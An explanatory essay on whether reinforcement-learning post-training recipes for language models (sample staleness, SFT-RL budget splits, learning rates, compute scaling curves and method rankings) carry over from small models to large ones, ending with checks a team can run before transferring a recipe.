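RLHF with a learned reward model may improve large policies less than small ones. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained GLM policies with 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on mathematics, coding and science questions fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. These figures appear to be percentage points, since the scores published for one 9-billion-parameter run imply a gain of 4.5 points.

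Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model limit the gains. When they trained the 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO and four responses per prompt, its average score rose by 1.6 points with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and by 2.8 with a 32-billion-parameter one. Stale samples could also have limited the gains. The team made eight updates on each batch, so the samples lagged the policy by an average of 3.5 updates, and they did not report a comparison with fresh samples.

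Gains also shrank with model size in *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which mostly used rewards that a program can check. Reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition by 7.3 points and a 14-billion-parameter model's by 2.2. The two models differ in more than size, because the smaller one also learned to answer without reasoning first.

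A large model can look tolerant of stale samples because it gains less from training and so has fewer points to lose. Suppose stale samples halved the gain at both ends of the range that Hou and colleagues tested. The 9-billion-parameter policy would lose 2.2 points and the 200-billion-parameter policy only 0.95. Even if the larger policy lost its entire gain, it would lose only 1.9 points, still less than the smaller policy's 2.2. A team that measured only points lost could therefore approve a recipe that did not improve the larger model.

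Small gains are also harder to measure. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and a team does $n$ runs with fresh samples and $n$ with stale ones. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For a true loss of $d$ points to be twice this error, the team needs

$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is one point, two runs of each kind are enough to detect a loss of 2.2 points, but detecting a loss of 0.95 points takes nine of each. The most expensive model to train therefore also needs the most runs.

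### How to split a training budget

*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether recipes transfer between model sizes. The researchers divided a fixed number of labelled examples between two stages of training, using 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for DPO or GRPO. They tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following, summarization and helpfulness.

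The single best split did not carry over reliably from small models to large ones, especially in the Qwen2.5 family. The range of nearly optimal splits carried over better. If $P(r)$ is the score when a share $r$ of the examples goes to supervised fine-tuning, this range is

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \big\{\, r : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(r') \,\big\}$$

With $\varepsilon = 10\%$, the range includes every split that keeps at least 90% of the best score. In 7-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, this range covered 55% to 75% of all possible splits on most tasks.

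Wang, Verma and colleagues recommend testing the five splits on the smallest model in a family and choosing the middle of its near-optimal range. In their runs on models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, the larger model with this choice reached at least 95% of its best score in 94.3% of cases, and at least 90% in 97.1%.

These success rates are less impressive than they look, because many splits fall within the tolerance. On most tasks, a split chosen at random would have met the 10% tolerance more than half the time. The range of acceptable splits also tends to widen with model size because larger models score higher, which has little to do with robustness. A 5% tolerance allows a loss of two points if the best score is 40%, but four if it is 80%. Wang, Verma and colleagues make the same caveat. Their results are also limited to LoRA training and to tests on the kind of task each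 model had trained on.

Choosing a lag this way would be riskier than choosing a split, because a poor split usually reduces performance somewhat, while a lag just above the stability limit can cause collapse. The middle of a small model's safe range is half its maximum lag, and a large model would become unstable at that lag if its own limit were lower.

### Do learning rates transfer?

Learning rates matter even more for staleness than budget splits do, because the rate and the lag together determine how far the policy has moved. For pretraining, a partial solution called μP lets developers tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. It rescales the initial weights, learning rates and outputs of certain layers so that the two models train similarly.

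*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that this also works for mixture-of-experts models of different widths. The best learning rate still depended on training length, so the method adds a cube-root rule that halves the rate for a run eight times as long. Best rates can also differ between parts of a model. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the best rate for the router fell from 0.00076 at 500 million parameters to 0.00049 at 4 billion, while the best rate for the embeddings showed no steady trend.

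Reinforcement learning has no rule that is as well established, so researchers often repeat the search for each model. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) describes separate searches for GRPO's learning rate at 1.2 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, followed by runs with three seeds at each chosen rate.

In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) instead used identical settings for two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters. The average score on nine mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.7% to 54.9% for one model and from 56.7% to 64.3% for the other. Neither needed its own tuning, despite their very different starting scores. This is encouraging evidence that settings transfer between models of the same size, but the study didn't test transfer to a larger one.

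The learning rate can also determine which method performs better in a comparison. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) reports that GRPO was more sensitive to the rate than on-policy distillation, but did better when each method used its best rate. A comparison at one shared rate could have favoured distillation just because poor tuning affects it less.

In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (2026), none of 18 runs clearly improved web-browsing agents with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters on tasks they had already largely mastered. A middle learning rate made the agents worse, and a high one made them collapse. GRPO helped only where the agents still had room to improve, so testing on tasks that are too easy could lead a team to reject a useful method.

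### Predicting a longer run or a larger model

Researchers can also fit a curve to early results and use it to predict later ones. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* uses

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C$ is the computing power used so far, $R_0$ the starting score and $A$ the ceiling. The model reaches half of its total gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU hours of training for a dense 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted its score at 100,000 hours. A similar fit worked for Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Three repeated runs put the margin of error for the ceiling at about two percentage points.

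These curves can help a team avoid choosing a recipe just because it learns quickly. Suppose two recipes both start at 20%, with $B = 1$. One has a ceiling of 55% and gets halfway there after 1,000 GPU hours, while the other has a ceiling of 65% and gets halfway there after 4,000. After 1,000 hours the faster recipe leads 38% to 29%, but after 16,000 hours it trails 53% to 56%. In the study, this kind of reversal occurred with batch size, as small batches did better early in training and large ones did better later.

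However, each curve describes only one model. Predicting how an 8-billion-parameter model will do with twice as much training is a different problem from predicting how a 400-billion-parameter model will do, and the study leaves scaling laws across model sizes to future work. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that even predictions for a single model were not equally reliable across tasks. They were highly reliable in mathematics up to twice the compute used to fit the curve, but varied more in coding and planning.

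Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did make predictions across sizes. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, repeating each setup three times. They fitted the results to

$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

Here $L$ is the share of test problems that the model gets wrong, $N$ is its number of parameters, and $k$ measures how fast errors fall as compute grows. $E(N)$ sets the overall level of errors at each size, and $K_{\max}$ and $N_0$ are constants. A fit to the models with up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted $k$ for the 72-billion-parameter model. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

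In this formula, $k$ grows with model size but levels off. If $N_0$ were 10 billion, for example, a 10-billion-parameter model would have half the maximum learning efficiency, a 72-billion-parameter model 88%, and a 400-billion-parameter model 98%.

Higher efficiency in larger models is compatible with the shrinking gains that Hou and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. For example, a small model whose error rate falls from 60% to 45% gains 15 points and eliminates a quarter of its errors. A large model that goes from 20% to 14% gains only 6 points but eliminates 30% of its errors. The studies also used different kinds of reward. Tan and colleagues checked answers against known solutions, which avoids the errors of a learned reward model.

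The prediction for 72 billion parameters covers a much smaller jump than many developers need to make. That model is 2.25 times as large as the next largest in the fit, whereas going from 1 billion to 400 billion parameters is a 400-fold increase. Tan and colleagues also tested only dense models and did not vary staleness. They used the same learning rate at every size, so efficiency may have levelled off partly because that rate suited the largest models less well.

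Their results also show that a curve fitted to one skill can fail to show damage to another. As the models improved at mathematics, the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. A developer who looked only at the mathematics curve would have approved the recipe without noticing this decline.

### When the ranking of methods reverses

Li's comparison of post-training methods on grade-school mathematics suggests that a small test can't always identify the best method for a large model, which is a less demanding task than predicting the model's score. The comparison includes SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token. The table shows accuracy for the starting Qwen2.5 models and three offline methods.

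| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO did worst at the three smaller model sizes and best at the largest. A team that tested only the smaller sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, would have rejected it with some confidence, since the result was the same at each.

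Much of this reversal comes from answer format. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict marking, which requires a particular format, and 62.9% under more flexible marking. At 7 billion parameters, flexible marking would lower SimPO's score to about 80.9% and raise that of supervised fine-tuning to about 80.3%, shrinking the gap from 9.4 points to 0.6.

The 7-billion-parameter models were also trained with LoRA, while the smaller ones in the table had all their weights updated. This probably matters less, since SimPO scored 6.9% with either approach at 3 billion parameters. A larger problem is that a software bug caused runs with supposedly different seeds to use the training data in the same order. Li fixed the bug and confirmed the rankings at 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The SimPO and DPO results at 7 billion still show no variation between seeds,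 so each is effectively a single run.

CISPO, a version of GRPO, scored 0.15% at 0.5 billion parameters and 5.2% at 1.5 billion in the same comparison, but its failure may have nothing to do with model size. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that a method with the same name was the best of three losses tested at 8 billion parameters. That version caps the importance ratio but still learns from every token, whereas Li reports clipping rates of 73% to 85%. A team that assumed the two methods were the same might reject the second without having tested it properly.

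Software can also make small models seem less trainable than they are. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, used PPO to train five models with 70 million to 410 million parameters on three datasets. They traced the failures to three causes:

- The software sometimes froze the weights that training was supposed to change.
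- In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, 16-bit arithmetic could produce importance ratios above one million.
- Errors in the reward model could push the policy towards incoherent text.

After they had dealt with all three, every combination of model and dataset trained stably.

Frozen weights could also produce a false pass in a staleness test. A policy that never changes always matches its old samples, so it would never collapse and would appear perfectly tolerant of stale data.

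A safeguard that seems unnecessary on a small model may also matter on a larger one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that computing the final layer at 32-bit precision made little difference to the complete recipe on the dense 8-billion-parameter model but improved training on the larger mixture-of-experts model. A team that dropped this step after testing only the smaller model would have chosen a worse recipe for the larger one.

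### Choosing between online DPO and PPO

Suppose a team compares online DPO with PPO on a dense 1-billion-parameter model and must then choose a method for a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. In this invented example, both methods raise the small model's score from 30% to 50% with fresh samples. With samples that are about 30 updates old on average, online DPO reaches 46% and PPO 36%, so online DPO keeps 80% of its gain and PPO keeps 30%.

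If several seeds agree, the team can conclude that online DPO tolerates this lag better than PPO on this model and task, with these learning rates and this training length. Noukhovitch and colleagues found the same ranking at 410 million parameters. The result is a good reason to test online DPO on a larger model, but not to rule out PPO.

Which method will do better on the large model depends on how much each gains from fresh samples, $G$, and what share of that gain it keeps with stale ones, $s$. If both methods start from the same model, PPO does better when

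$$s_{\text{PPO}}\,G_{\text{PPO}} > s_{\text{DPO}}\,G_{\text{DPO}}$$

If online DPO still keeps 80% of its gain from fresh data, and PPO's gain from fresh data is the same size, PPO must keep more than 80% to beat it. If PPO's gain from fresh data is one and a half times as large, keeping 54% is enough. The team knows both methods' gains and the fractions they keep at 1 billion parameters, but doesn't know any of these at 400 billion. The Pythia size sweep can't supply the missing comparison because it used only online DPO.

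The team may also have tested the wrong lag. If it can keep the samples in the large run only one update behind the model, the difference in tolerance may hardly matter. At that lag, the 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained by Noukhovitch and colleagues lost almost nothing with either method. The team should then choose mainly by how well each method works with fresh samples.

Choosing online DPO could also be a false approval. Changes in expert routing can distort PPO's importance ratios, a problem the dense model doesn't have. Online DPO doesn't use those ratios, but its policy can also come to select different experts than its starting version does. The small test can't show which method these routing changes would harm more.

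A sensible next step would be to run both methods on a small mixture-of-experts model from the same family as the target, at the lag planned for the large run. If the team has no time for that, it should reduce the lag rather than rely on the large model's tolerance, which nobody has measured at that size. Fresher samples take more time or compute, but they make the outcome depend less on that tolerance.

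### Checks before transfer

Before relying on a trend across model sizes, a team should test at least three sizes, ideally from one model family. In Zheng, Zhao and Chen's experiments, the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters lost more points than the 1.7-billion and 8-billion models. A team that tested only the two smaller models would see tolerance fall with size, while a team that tested only the two larger ones would see it rise. For each size, the team should record the score before training and the scores after training on fresh and on stale data.

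The team should vary lag and learning rate together at every model size, because their product may determine whether training is stable. Three lags (including zero) and three learning rates make nine settings per size, or 27 across three sizes. With three seeds each, that comes to 81 runs per method. To save compute, the team could first run one seed per setting, then repeat only the settings it might use and those closest to collapse.

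Running several seeds is useful only if the seeds change the training run. In Li's first supervised runs, supposedly different seeds usually produced exactly the same accuracy. A team should check that the order of the data differs between seeds, and treat identical scores as a warning. It should also confirm that the weights change during training and that clipping is active.

The team should then write down a prediction for a larger model that it left out of the trend, before training that model. In Li's experiments, SimPO was the worst method at the three smaller sizes, and the reversal appeared only at the fourth. The held-out model should share the target's architecture, so a plan for a large mixture-of-experts model needs a smaller mixture-of-experts model for this test. If the prediction fails, the team has no good basis for extrapolating further.

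Every run should measure safety as well as reward, with tests that cover at least refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks and truthfulness. Each should be scored separately before and after training, because an average can hide damage, as it did with jailbreak resistance in Joshi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model. The team should run these tests with both fresh and stale samples, and decide in advance how large a drop would rule out a recipe, whatever its reward.
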